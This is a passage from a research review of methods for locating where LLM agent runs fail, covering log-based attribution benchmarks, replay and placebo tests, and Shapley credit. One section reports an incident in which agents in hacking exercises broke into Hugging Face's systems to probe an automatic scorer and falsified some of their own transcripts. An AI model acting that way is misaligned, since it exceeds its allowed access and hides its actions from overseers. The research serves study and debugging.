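*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) similarly varies whether an agent's history is accurate while keeping the environment the same, then varies the environment while keeping the history the same. It finds that removing an error from the history does harm when the error remains in the environment, possibly because the agent has less reason to look for a fault that its history no longer mentions.

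### Deleting one document at a time

An investigator with a real log has to choose which parts of the history to test, and would probably start with those that look most relevant. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, tested whether apparent relevance is a good guide. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B and answered 1,000 questions, searching Wikipedia up to four times for each. They deleted each document the agent read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run, which gave 23,322 comparisons.

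They scored a document's causal effect by how much deleting it worsened the final answer, worsened the results of the next search, or increased the number of turns. To measure apparent relevance, they gave a model only that document and checked whether it improved the model's answer to the question. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026. The correlation was also close to zero (−0.016) when they measured relevance with standard search-engine scores.

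One question was which party the sixth governor of Hawaii belonged to. One passage identified the governor as Linda Lingle but didn't mention her party, so its only use was to give the agent a name to search for. Names found only in relevant documents appeared in the agent's next search 6.1 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for names found only in irrelevant documents. This fits the explanation that some documents matter because of what they lead the agent to look up.

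About 36 per cent of the documents looked irrelevant by the first measure, but deleting them made the answer worse. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that this figure adds little to the correlation. Only 3.3 per cent of documents improved the answer on their own, so nearly every document whose deletion did harm would fall into this group.

The measure of causal effect may also be very noisy. The median deletion changed nothing, and deletions made final answers very slightly better on average. Helpful and harmful deletions roughly cancelled out, as they would if any small change to the text could redirect the search. Such noise would push the correlation towards zero even if relevant documents did matter more. Swapping one irrelevant document for another would show how much changing the text disrupts the search, regardless of relevance.

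The results still give an investigator good reason not to rule something out because it looks irrelevant, as a column heading might.

### Testing the milligram assumption

The sentence at step 3 and the heading "dose_mg" both carry the same false information, so deleting only one of them might change nothing. An investigator could instead continue the run from just after step 3 in four versions, many times each:

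| | Heading "dose_mg" | Heading "dose" |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about milligrams kept | The original run | Error in the text only |
| Sentence removed | Error in the file only | No error in either |

If the agent reports milligrams in every version except the last, the sentence or the heading alone is enough to cause the error. If it does so only when the heading says "dose_mg", the error comes from the file. It might also report milligrams just as often in the last version, because the model can guess the unit again. In that case the earlier statement made little difference, and the investigator should ask why the agent guesses instead of opening the data dictionary.

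An outsider who can't edit a commercial model's reasoning can usually still change the file.

To test whether the false sentence made the agent more likely to invent its appeal to the protocol at step 9, the investigator could also replace that sentence with an unsupported statement about something unrelated, such as the season of the trial. If the agent then appeals to the protocol more often than it does with no unsupported statement in its history, the effect resembles self-conditioning and doesn't depend on the unit.

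### Planted errors and an agent's own

Planting an error in an agent's history can show what effect it has, but not how often agents make such errors. Planted errors may also affect a model differently from the errors it makes unprompted. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted errors and found a 64.5 per cent "blind spot" across 14 models that don't reason before answering, in which they missed errors attributed to themselves but corrected identical ones attributed to a user. For the errors the models made themselves, the researchers could establish only that the models had the knowledge to catch at least 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. This minimum doesn't contradict the larger figure, but the true size of the problem remains uncertain.

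A large model would rarely write 5 × 16 = 96 by itself, so when it rereads the text, this planted error may stand out more than one of its own, which was likely enough for it to write and may still seem plausible. Planted errors can also clash with the text around them. Sinha and colleagues note that if they change an answer but leave the correct working above it, the model may react to the contradiction instead of the error.

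Jin and colleagues avoid these problems by using code that the agents wrote themselves, but their correct-code condition replaces all of an agent's earlier changes at once. To combine the advantages of both approaches in the drug-trial case, an investigator could run the first three steps many times, keep the runs where the agent wrote "milligrams" unprompted, and correct the sentence and the heading in a random half of them. The error would then be the agent's own, and the investigator would have written only the correction.

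## Annotated logs and incident reports

An investigator must be able to run an agent again to correct its error and watch what follows. Often she has only logs, perhaps thousands, from runs that somebody else set up. She still needs them, because an agent can fail without any error message. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that many failures are visible only in the log.

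In the usual test of failure attribution, people read the logs of failed runs and label the decisive step in each. A language model then reads the same logs without the labels, and its score is the share of runs in which it names the labelled step. A high score shows that the model agrees with the labellers, who may have picked the wrong step.

### Three ways to read a log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced this test with Who&When, a collection of failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Their best scores were 53.5 per cent for naming the responsible agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the decisive step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. They tried three ways of reading:

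- *Whole log:* the model reads everything and then names a step.
- *Step by step:* the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be the decisive error.
- *Bisection:* the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half, and continues until one step is left.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on 184 runs from Who&When. The table gives the results for GLM-5.2, one of those models.

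| Method | Right agent | Right step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% |
| Bisection | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% |

Of the three methods, reading the whole log was the best at finding the responsible agent and the worst at finding the exact step, although about 29 per cent of its answers were off by only one step. A model that reads step by step can concentrate on one position, but if it stops at an apparent mistake, it misses any later correction by the agent. If bisection picks the wrong half of the log even once, it can no longer find the decisive step.

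### Locating hallucinations

*AgentHallu* applies the same kind of test to 693 runs with an average of 7.6 steps. It counts a run as hallucinated if the final answer is wrong, as it was in 443 runs. This definition is broad enough to include a missing tool call, which involves no false statement, and in one of the five categories the false information comes from the user. The last two columns show how often models identified the responsible step after reading the whole log.

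| Category | Typical faults | Runs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of five commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Invented facts, subgoals that don't fit the task | 67 | 25.4% | 26.9% |
| Retrieval | Poor search queries, misleading summaries | 82 | 45.1% | 34.6% |
| Reasoning | Wrong inferences or calculations | 118 | 64.4% | 54.9% |
| Human interaction | Wrong information from the user | 73 | 50.7% | 47.9% |
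| Tool use | Missing or unnecessary calls, wrong arguments | 103 | 14.6% | 11.6% |
| All | | 443 | 41.1% | 35.7% |

The paper defines the responsible step, like the decisive step, by what would have happened if the agent had continued from a corrected version of that step.

In the drug-trial run, correcting step 3, where the agent guessed the unit, would probably have been enough. So would correcting step 9, where it could still have looked up the unit and reported the right one. Step 3 is responsible because it came first, unless correcting step 2 would also have been enough. At step 2 the agent opened the data file but not the data dictionary. Nothing it did there was wrong in itself, but if a correct version of that step includes opening both, then step 2 is responsible. The definition doesn't specify what a correct step looks like, so whoever applies it has to decide.

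The researchers located the responsible step by reading the logs rather than re-running the agent. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the correct answers, each wrote a worked solution to every task. Models then used these solutions to suggest a responsible step, and ten annotators with graduate training checked the suggestions and traced each error to its source. Before discussion, the annotators agreed 98.9 per cent of the time on whether a run contained a hallucination, but only 77.9 per cent of the time on the responsible step, and 69.2 per cent for general-assistant tasks. They settled their disagreements by discussion. They might have agreed less often if each had started without a suggestion.

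The best model under the standard procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the responsible step in 41.1 per cent of hallucinated runs, compared with 8.7 per cent for random guessing. Reading step by step raised GPT-5's accuracy from 32.7 to 42.7 per cent, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but GPT-5 had to process more than three times as much text. Longer runs were harder, with GPT-5's accuracy on whole logs falling from 40.3 per cent for runs of up to five steps to 23.9 per cent for runs of eleven or more.

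These figures come from runs chosen to be difficult. The researchers had four models judge every run and removed the runs on which all four agreed. Those four were also among the 13 models they later tested. Accuracy on ordinary runs is therefore probably higher than 41.1 per cent. The models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better too.

The 11.6 per cent that the paper's abstract gives for tool use is the average of the five commercial models, according to the paper's results, although the introduction attributes it to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini scored 14.6 per cent, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest in this category, at 19.4 per cent. The annotators, by contrast, agreed on the step more often for tool-use tasks (85.4 per cent) than for any other kind. One likely reason is that they had the right answer and a worked solution, whereas the models had only the log. If an agent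 fails to make a call it should have made, the log has no entry for it, as with the unopened data dictionary in the drug-trial run.

Readers may sometimes have good reason to disagree about what caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several valid attributions, and that much of the weakness reported in models' attributions comes from tests that accept only one. A developer could reasonably blame the drug-trial error on the guess at step 3, on the failure to open the dictionary, or on the final report, which nobody checked against a source. Each diagnosis suggests a different repair. The argument is convincing for debugging, but a test that accepts more answers is also easier to pass.

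### Tracing which step depends on which

Models asked to find the step that caused a failure often pick one that is too late. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this problem *downstream contamination*. A plausible but wrong value in a tool call may lead to a series of error messages and failed retries, and a model that judges each step separately will tend to blame the last retry. Several methods try to avoid this by building a graph that shows which earlier steps each step takes information from.

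Deng and colleagues build their graph from two kinds of link. Some follow from the conventions of the system, such as the link between a tool request and its result. A language model adds the others by identifying where a later step uses an earlier statement or value. The model then flags suspicious steps, traces their information backwards and forwards through the graph, and chooses the step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

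In one run, an agent had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. It retrieved a table of rankings at step 12, compared the lists at step 16 and reported five films at step 19, when the correct answer was six. The table ranked *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but at step 16 the agent included *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead of *Demon Slayer*. Following the links back from step 19 shows that the table was correct and the agent misread it, so the method identified step 16 as the source of the error, as the human annotators had. With GLM-5.2, the method identified the step annotators had labelled in 52.7 per cent of Who&When runs, compared with 43.5 per cent for the next best method.

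*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has a model describe how the task should have gone. The model is given the task, the available tools, the agents' roles and the failed answer, but not the steps in between. This is a sensible precaution, because a run built on an early mistake can look consistent from then on. The method then classifies the links between suspicious steps, for example by whether a later step builds on an earlier one, corrects it or ignores it, and discards errors that did not affect the final answer. Its best results were 46.0 per cent on runs from automatically generated systems, which average 9 steps, and 29.1 per cent on runs from hand-built systems, which average 29 steps.

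Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues get the links from attention instead. An open model reads the log, and the attention that a later step pays to an earlier one sets the strength of the link between them. Each step also receives a score *S* for how far its internal activity departs from the usual pattern. The method then adds part of the later steps' scores to the steps they drew on:

new score of step *i* = *S*(*i*) + γ × (average *S* of later steps, weighted by their links to *i*)

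The researchers choose γ, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose step 3 of the drug-trial run scores 1, step 9 scores 3, and step 9 is the only later step linked to step 3. With γ at 0.8, step 3's score rises to 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4. Step 9 stays at 3 because nothing comes after it, so step 3 now has the higher score and gets the blame. With a 9-billion-parameter model, this method identified the labelled step in 47.6 per cent of the shorter runs and 34.5 per cent of the longer ones.

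A reader has reconstructed each of these graphs. If a number from step 12 reappears at step 16, the agent probably got it from step 12, but could also have remembered it from training or copied it from somewhere else. The last method uses the attention of the model that reads the log, which may not be the model that ran the agent. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted documents that looked irrelevant and found that links a reader would think unimportant can also matter.

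Whether a correction would have saved the run is also a judgement. In Deng and colleagues' method, a language model makes that judgement from the log, and nobody runs the corrected version. Feeding the diagnoses back to agents still raised their accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points. Other researchers do run the corrected version.

### Errors that researchers planted

Who&When Pro, a larger collection from 2026, doesn't rely on locating errors by hand. Deng and colleagues note that its makers planted errors in a controlled way, so they know where each one is. But a planted error isn't necessarily what made the run fail, because the agent may also make mistakes of its own.

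Planted errors are much easier to find. In tests by Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 read the whole log and located the error in 69.7 per cent of 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, compared with 17.9 per cent on Who&When. Their own method reached 80.3 per cent on Who&When Pro and 52.7 per cent on Who&When. The planted errors may be easier to find because they clash with the text around them, like the false sums that researchers have inserted into models' reasoning. The labels in Who&When Pro may also be more accurate, and some of its runs have more than one acceptable answer. The comparison can't show how much each of these contributes to the difference.

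Files from this kind of dataset can also contain information, left over from the dataset's construction, that reveals where the errors are. A method that could read this information would score well without diagnosing anything. *BLADE* (2026), which tests another attribution method on both collections, removed such information.

### How models arrive at a step

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that identify the wrong step lack the relevant information or fail to use it. They first gave a range of models a simple prompt, and Claude Opus 4.8 identified the labelled step in 46.0 per cent of the shorter Who&When runs and 39.3 per cent of the longer ones. These results equal or exceed the best from Rafi and colleagues. A strong model without a dependency graph can apparently match an elaborate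 method built on weaker models, though the two studies didn't use exactly the same test runs.

The researchers then studied the internal activity of seven open models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. With the best prompting method they tried, Qwen 2.5 7B named the labelled step in 14.3 per cent of the shorter runs. A probe on its internal activity found the step in 47.6 per cent. Probes were more accurate than prompting for every model, and the researchers conclude that the models' internal activity contains information about where a run failed that their answers leave out.

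They also tried to bring this information into the answer. Just before the model answered, some attention heads tended to focus on the labelled step. Other heads had the most influence on which step number the model wrote. The researchers took a vote among the first group and pushed the second group towards the winning number. This raised step accuracy above what the best prompt achieved for every model on both sets of runs. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy rose from 14.3 to 30.2 per cent on the shorter runs.

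The intervention shows that the heads' attention contained useful information about the labels. It's much weaker evidence that the models had worked out why the runs failed. Zheng and colleagues trained the probes and selected the heads on labelled runs from the same collection, while the prompted models had no such help. A probe could learn that labels tend to fall at certain positions, or on certain kinds of message, and do well without any information about causes. The paper doesn't compare its probes with one given only each step's position. The test sets were also small. The percentages imply about 63 shorter runs and 28 longer ones. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activity at the responsible step closely resembled its activity at other steps, so any signal is probably subtle.

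### The last-step shortcut

Guessing the decisive step from its position alone can produce a very high score. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies customer-service agents on τ-bench, where an agent changes airline bookings or retail orders for a simulated customer. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state, so replaying the run can show whether it has a decisive step. After each change the agent made to the database, Naagarajan and Streif test whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. The decisive step is the first change after which the correct actions can no longer produce that state.

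Only 66 of 596 failed runs (11.1 per cent) had such a step. In most of the others, the agent simply stopped while it could still have reached the goal, often by handing the customer over to a human. The researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is necessarily near the end of the run. As a result, a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time in their collection. On the failures that replay could confirm, the same rule did little better than chance.

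Naagarajan and Streif propose that researchers report only the gain over such a rule:

gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best fixed rule

Each fixed rule picks the same position in every run, either the first, middle or last step. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers choose the best rule on a random half of the runs, measure its accuracy on the other half, and repeat this many times. If a method is right 80 per cent of the time and the best rule 75 per cent, they credit the method with only the 5-point difference. They applied this correction to 14 sets of runs from five benchmarks. The methods they tested did no better than the best rule on runs where the agent had given up, but several published systems kept a clear advantage on other sets.

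The range of 67 to 96 per cent therefore doesn't discredit every score in the field. *AgentHallu*, for instance, excludes runs that end without a proper answer, so it contains few of the failures that made the shortcut succeed. But the result does raise doubt about attributing each failure to a single step. If an agent stops while it could still succeed, every step it took may have been acceptable and the failure consists of steps it never took, but a method that must name one step will still name one.

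### Inferring a motive after an incident

Investigators of real incidents also work from logs, but they have no labelled answers to check their conclusions against. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes an explanation of why the agents did it.

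The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, which outsiders normally don't see. They concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the automatic scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

The order of events supports this, because the agents had found a way to produce the answers themselves well before the attack and so had little reason to steal them. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in an unintended way. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented this check. The agents passed this false belief on to one another, and it appears to have shaped much of what they did, similar to how the milligram assumption shaped the later steps of the drug-trial run.

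The word "seemed" is appropriate because the evidence has several weaknesses. The datasets missed a small part of the activity. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and had succeeded in about 7 per cent of those METR evaluated. The falsifications METR found were all small, but it may have missed others.

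Hint tests show that even authentic reasoning may leave out what caused an action. In this case the investigators could compare many agents, and a reason that recurs across hundreds of transcripts is unlikely to be a chance remark. But the agents read one another's messages, so they may have repeated an explanation that only a few had reached independently. Some may have acted mainly because another agent asked them to. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent.

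Readers of the report also see less of the evidence than METR did. OpenAI allowed METR to quote 30 passages of raw reasoning, and METR paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

### What goes along with failure

Logs are good evidence of the order of events, which can rule out some causes. For example, the appeal to the protocol at step 9 can't have caused the wrong unit at step 3. A large collection of logs also shows how often a fault occurs and which steps deserve a closer look. It's much harder to tell from logs whether something that often accompanies failure helps to cause it.

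In Naagarajan and Streif's data, failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones on airline tasks (AUROC 0.740) but slightly shorter on retail tasks (0.456). Someone who had read only the airline logs might have concluded that long runs lead to failure and limited the number of steps, which could have cut off runs that were about to succeed.

The researchers also tested a monitor that compared the wording of each run with the wording of successful runs. It distinguished failures from successes well, with an AUROC of 0.805. When the researchers changed the model that played the customer, the AUROC fell to 0.547, close to chance. The monitor's success had depended partly on which model played the customer. The researchers could not have discovered this from the original logs, because the same model played the customer in all of them.

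Suppose an investigator collects 100 logs of agents analysing the drug-trial data. In 50 of them the agent renamed the column "dose_mg", and 40 of those end with the wrong unit, compared with 10 of the 50 in which the agent left the heading alone. The new heading may have misled the agents at later steps, or the agents that renamed the column may already have been treating the doses as milligrams and would have reported milligrams under any heading. Both explanations fit the counts, so another thousand logs would make the counts more precise without showing which is right. To find out, she would have to take runs in which an agent had just renamed the column, change the heading back, and let the runs continue.

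## Re-running an agent from a chosen step

Changing a column heading back and letting the run continue is an example of a more general test that Shah calls Causal Agent Replay. The method treats a run as a *structural causal model*, a set of rules that each produce one part of the run from the parts before it. An investigator can override one rule and leave the others in place.

### Five ways to change a run

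At step *k*, the model draws an action *a*ₖ from its state *s*ₖ by one rule, and the environment returns a result *o*ₖ by another. The action and result join the history, which gives the next state. When the run ends, a function chosen by the investigator scores the outcome from 0 to 1. Shah defines five interventions on these rules.

| Intervention | Example in the drug-trial run |
|---|---|
| Redraw an action from the same model | Let the agent deal with the unlabelled dose column again |
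| Force an action | Make the agent open the data dictionary at step 3 |
| Replace a result | Return a data file at step 2 with the unit in its heading |
| Edit the history | Delete "Doses are in milligrams" before step 6 |
| Swap the model | Give the run to a different model from step 3 onwards |

After any of these changes, the agent chooses every later step again. Its choices are partly random, so Shah runs each continuation many times and reports how often the outcome is bad, with a confidence interval.

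### Redrawing one step redraws the rest

Shah's basic test is to redraw each step in turn and see how often the run then avoids the bad outcome. But redrawing a step also redraws everything after it. Suppose the drug-trial agent, given another try at step 3, would look up the unit 40 per cent of the time and otherwise guess milligrams. Suppose also that an agent that has guessed has a 10 per cent chance of checking the dictionary at step 9, before it reports. Restarting at step 3 then succeeds 46 per cent of the time (40 per cent, plus a tenth of the other 60). Restarting at step 1 also succeeds 46 per cent of the time, because the agent chooses again at step 3, so listing the files at step 1 seems to matter as much as guessing the unit at step 3.

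Shah's solution is to blame the *point of commitment*, the latest step where a redraw still has a statistically detectable effect. After that step, redraws no longer save the run. In this example the rule would pick step 9, where a redraw still rescues one run in ten, although the agent lost most of its chance of success at step 3. With only a few continuations, the effect at step 9 might be too small to detect, and the rule would pick step 3 instead. The answer can therefore depend on how many continuations the investigator runs.

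Shah validated the method only on synthetic models, which are small artificial runs with a known cause. In one three-step run, the method correctly identified the middle step as the one that decided the outcome. The demonstrations with language models used imitation tools, so they don't show how well the method finds causes in real failures.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used real runs of a coding agent and a different way of separating the steps. They estimate *V*, the agent's chance of success if it continues from a given point, and compare its value on either side of each step:

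drop at step *t* = *V*(before step *t*) − *V*(after step *t*)

In the drug-trial example, *V* falls from 46 to 10 per cent at step 3 and from 10 to zero at step 9. It doesn't change at the other steps, so step 1 gets no blame. The two drops add up to the agent's original 46 per cent chance of success. Several steps can share responsibility, and the one with the largest drop counts as decisive.

The researchers applied this to 47 failed runs of an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, using 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per run. Steps that judge models had labelled as the first mistake showed no drop in 66 per cent of cases. Abandoning a run at the point chosen from these measurements and restarting the task with the remaining step budget raised the expected success rate from 44 to 57 per cent, whereas restarting at a judge's labelled step brought no gain. The exact location of the largest drop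 is less certain, because only 13 of the 47 runs had at least 32 continuations on each side of it.

Redraws and drops compare an agent with its own usual behaviour, so they can miss a habitual mistake. To find one, an investigator has to force a different action. If the drug-trial agent wrote "milligrams" 98 per cent of the time, its chance of success would be low before step 3 and barely lower afterwards. Neither method would show much wrong with that step, although forcing the agent to open the dictionary there might repair nearly every run. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts.

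### Comparing a correction with a placebo

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis use forced actions to test how well models diagnose failures. They give a model the full log of a failed run and tell it that the run failed, but not why. The model then names one step and one replacement action. The researchers restore the environment to just before that step, carry out the replacement, and let the original agent finish the task. They repeat this five times. They also do five runs with the agent's original action, as a placebo, to measure how often the agent recovers without help.

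causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The researchers removed or shortened any free text in the diagnosing model's replacement action to keep the model from simply giving the agent instructions.

The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. The simulation is deterministic, so the researchers could rebuild any earlier state by repeating the recorded actions and checking that every result matched exactly. They selected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, from tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts. For each selected run, at most one of five continuations succeeded when the researchers replayed the agent's own first irreversible action.

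One of these runs failed because of an incomplete email to a customer. The table gives four of the diagnoses.

| Step | Replacement action | Success with replacement | Success with original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a corrected email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
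| 42 | Issue a larger refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The result at step 42 shows why the placebo must start from the same step as the correction. Replaying the original refund there gave the agent another chance to write the email, and it did so correctly in three of five continuations. The larger refund made runs fail that would otherwise have recovered.

Across all 62 runs, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair of the 13 models, at +51.3 points (95 per cent interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3. Replaying the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7 per cent of the time, but its causal repair was −0.6 points, close to the zero expected when nothing has been corrected.

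Although the top and bottom scores are 19 points apart, the results don't establish a ranking. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and about four of those would differ significantly at the 5 per cent level by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, no pair differed significantly. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, where Claude Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4, which would have put it fourth.

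In 57 of the 62 failures, at least one continuation succeeded after some model's correction. Failures with several errors were the hardest to repair. For the 13 runs with at least three kinds of error in the final result, the average causal repair was only +13.4 points.

### How many continuations an answer needs

Suppose an investigator restores the drug-trial run to step 3 and corrects both the sentence and the heading to micrograms. The agent then reports the right effect in 4 of 5 continuations. With the original step 3, it does so in 1 of 5, perhaps because it sometimes opens the dictionary later. The causal repair is 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points.

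That seems like a large effect, but ten continuations are too few to be confident in it. If the correction made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.21). If the investigator runs 20 continuations of each kind and gets 16 successes against 4, the difference is still 60 points, but *p* is about 0.0004.

She should also adjust for the number of steps she tested. If she tries corrections at all nine steps and reports only the most successful, she has had nine chances to be misled. A simple and cautious adjustment is to multiply the smallest *p* by nine, which raises 0.0004 to about 0.004. That is still strong evidence.

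*ReplayRCA* averages over 62 runs, so five continuations per correction are enough to measure how well a model diagnoses failures in general. The results are much less informative about any one failure. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same runs again, its average score changed by only 3.5 points, but its score on a typical run changed by 21 points.

### Why a repair need not identify the cause

A correction can succeed at a step where nothing had gone wrong. Forcing the drug-trial agent to open the data dictionary at step 1 would probably save the run, although listing the files was a reasonable way to begin. Forcing this at step 9, six steps after the mistake, might also work. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy would repair the run, as would making it issue the right amount, and either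 correction earns credit under their score. They acknowledge that the score measures whether an intervention works, not where the failure began.

Replay can therefore establish which changes would have helped, but someone still has to decide which step was a mistake. That decision depends partly on what the investigator accepts as a correct alternative. Naagarajan and Streif extended their test to more environments, looking for steps after which the correct actions could no longer save a run. Using replay, they found such a step in 7.6 per cent of a coding agent's failures and 87.4 per cent of failures in telephone-company customer service. They report that two ways of interpreting the repair gave very different answers for the coding agent.

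A repair may also succeed by luck. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) took 536 failures of systems with several agents and reran the tasks from the beginning, up to three times, with no advice. This repaired 6.9 per cent of the failures, while having another agent criticise the failed attempt repaired only 3.7 per cent. In one rerun, the system gave the accepted answer of 30 per cent but admitted that it had relied on general historical patterns, not on the evidence the task required, so the repair did not show why the first attempt had failed.

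Without a placebo, we can mistake a lucky re-run for evidence that a step caused the failure. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) have a model propose three corrections for each step and call the step responsible if any of them turns failure into success. Suppose a step had nothing to do with the failure, but fresh continuations from it succeed 20 per cent of the time. The probability that at least one of three succeeds is then 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, so the method would wrongly call the step responsible almost half the time.

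Bonagiri and colleagues report repairing 42.7 per cent of 1,299 failures, but they re-ran the corrected version only on programming tasks. For the other 811 failures, a language model predicted whether the correction would have worked. The model that proposed the corrections was also given the right answer and told not to use it directly. When the researchers removed the answer, the proposals' success rate fell by 21 percentage points on one set of web-search questions, although it rose slightly on programming tasks. Some of the repairs may have worked because they gave the agent information it had been missing, which doesn't show that the corrected step was at fault.

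### Two errors that would each suffice

Replay can also fail to find a real cause. Suppose the drug-trial agent guessed the wrong unit at step 3 and, at step 5, added blood pressure readings from 12 weeks when the user had asked for 24. Either error is enough to make the report wrong, so the report stays wrong if the investigator corrects only one of them and re-runs the agent. Testing one step at a time would therefore miss both causes.

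*CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which traces the losses of financial agents, calls this *overdetermination*, meaning that either event alone is enough to cause the loss, so neither is necessary. Its remedy is to look for the smallest set of corrections that together remove the loss. The same problem arises when two agents do the same job. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that removing either agent makes no difference because the other still does the job, so a method that removes one agent at a time gives neither any credit.

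*Shapley values*, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide the credit by considering every combination. Let *Y*(*S*) be the probability of failure when only the errors in the set *S* remain and the investigator has corrected the others. With *N* errors, the share of error *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*N* − |*S*| − 1)! / *N*!] × [*Y*(*S* with *i*) − *Y*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. This is the average increase in failure from adding error *i*, taken over every order in which one could add the errors. With two errors that each suffice, whichever comes first raises the probability of failure from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each error comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a share of ½.

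Shah tested Shapley values on a different, synthetic run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The method gave the two steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, close to an even split of the correct total of 0.91. Redrawing one step at a time gave effects that added up to more than 0.91, because it counted some responsibility twice.

An even split can therefore mean two different things:

| Errors that remain | Either error is enough | Only both together cause failure |
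|---|---|---|
| Neither | Success | Success |
| Step 3 only | Failure | Success |
| Step 5 only | Failure | Success |
| Both | Failure | Failure |
| Shapley share of each | ½ | ½ |

If the run fails only when both errors are present, a developer can fix it by correcting either one. If either error alone makes the run fail, she has to correct both. The Shapley shares are the same in both cases, so she also needs the results for each combination of errors.

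To get those results, the investigator also has to control what the agent does after each correction. If she corrects step 3 and lets the agent continue freely, it will redo step 5 and may happen to choose the right readings. To test the unit alone, she has to make the agent repeat its original action at step 5.

The number of combinations doubles with each step. The nine steps of the drug-trial run have 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and running 20 continuations of each would mean 10,240 continuations in total. Shah and *MACIE* (2025), which applies Shapley values to groups of agents, both reduce this number by sampling combinations at random. An investigator who already suspects two errors needs only the four combinations in the table.

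### Whether the restored run is the same run

All of these comparisons assume that the investigator has restored the run correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should measure this by reporting how often a restored, unedited run agrees with the original. They found no existing method that did so. To support a claim that an agent acted because of something in its history, they want a test that freezes a working state of the run, changes only the history the agent reads, and lets the run continue. They would also accept a method that needs less computation, if it had been validated against such tests.

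They illustrate the danger of relying on logs with ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs that includes attacks on agents. They asked whether harmful instructions were more effective in an online service's response or in a local source, such as a file or stored memory. Among the runs they could classify, 84.9 per cent of unsafe actions followed instructions in a service response. But ActBench's builders had put the instructions there in 84.6 per cent of the classified tasks, so the high percentage is not evidence that service responses are more dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour it sought, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data are therefore compatible with no difference or a substantial one in either direction.

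Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tested whether copies of a saved state behave like the original run. They used 24 states of a simulated environment in which tool calls sometimes fail at random. A fixed script, not a language model, chose the actions. They restored each state five times, and all five copies agreed in every case. But the copies behaved differently from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

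The copies differed from the live run because the saved state did not record how far the run had got through its sequence of random numbers. A program usually takes its random numbers from a long fixed sequence, determined by a starting value called a seed. The copies had the same seed but started the sequence again from the beginning, so their tool calls failed at different moments from those in the live run. They agreed with one another because they all started from the same position. When the researchers saved and restored the live run's position too, all 24 states matched the live run.

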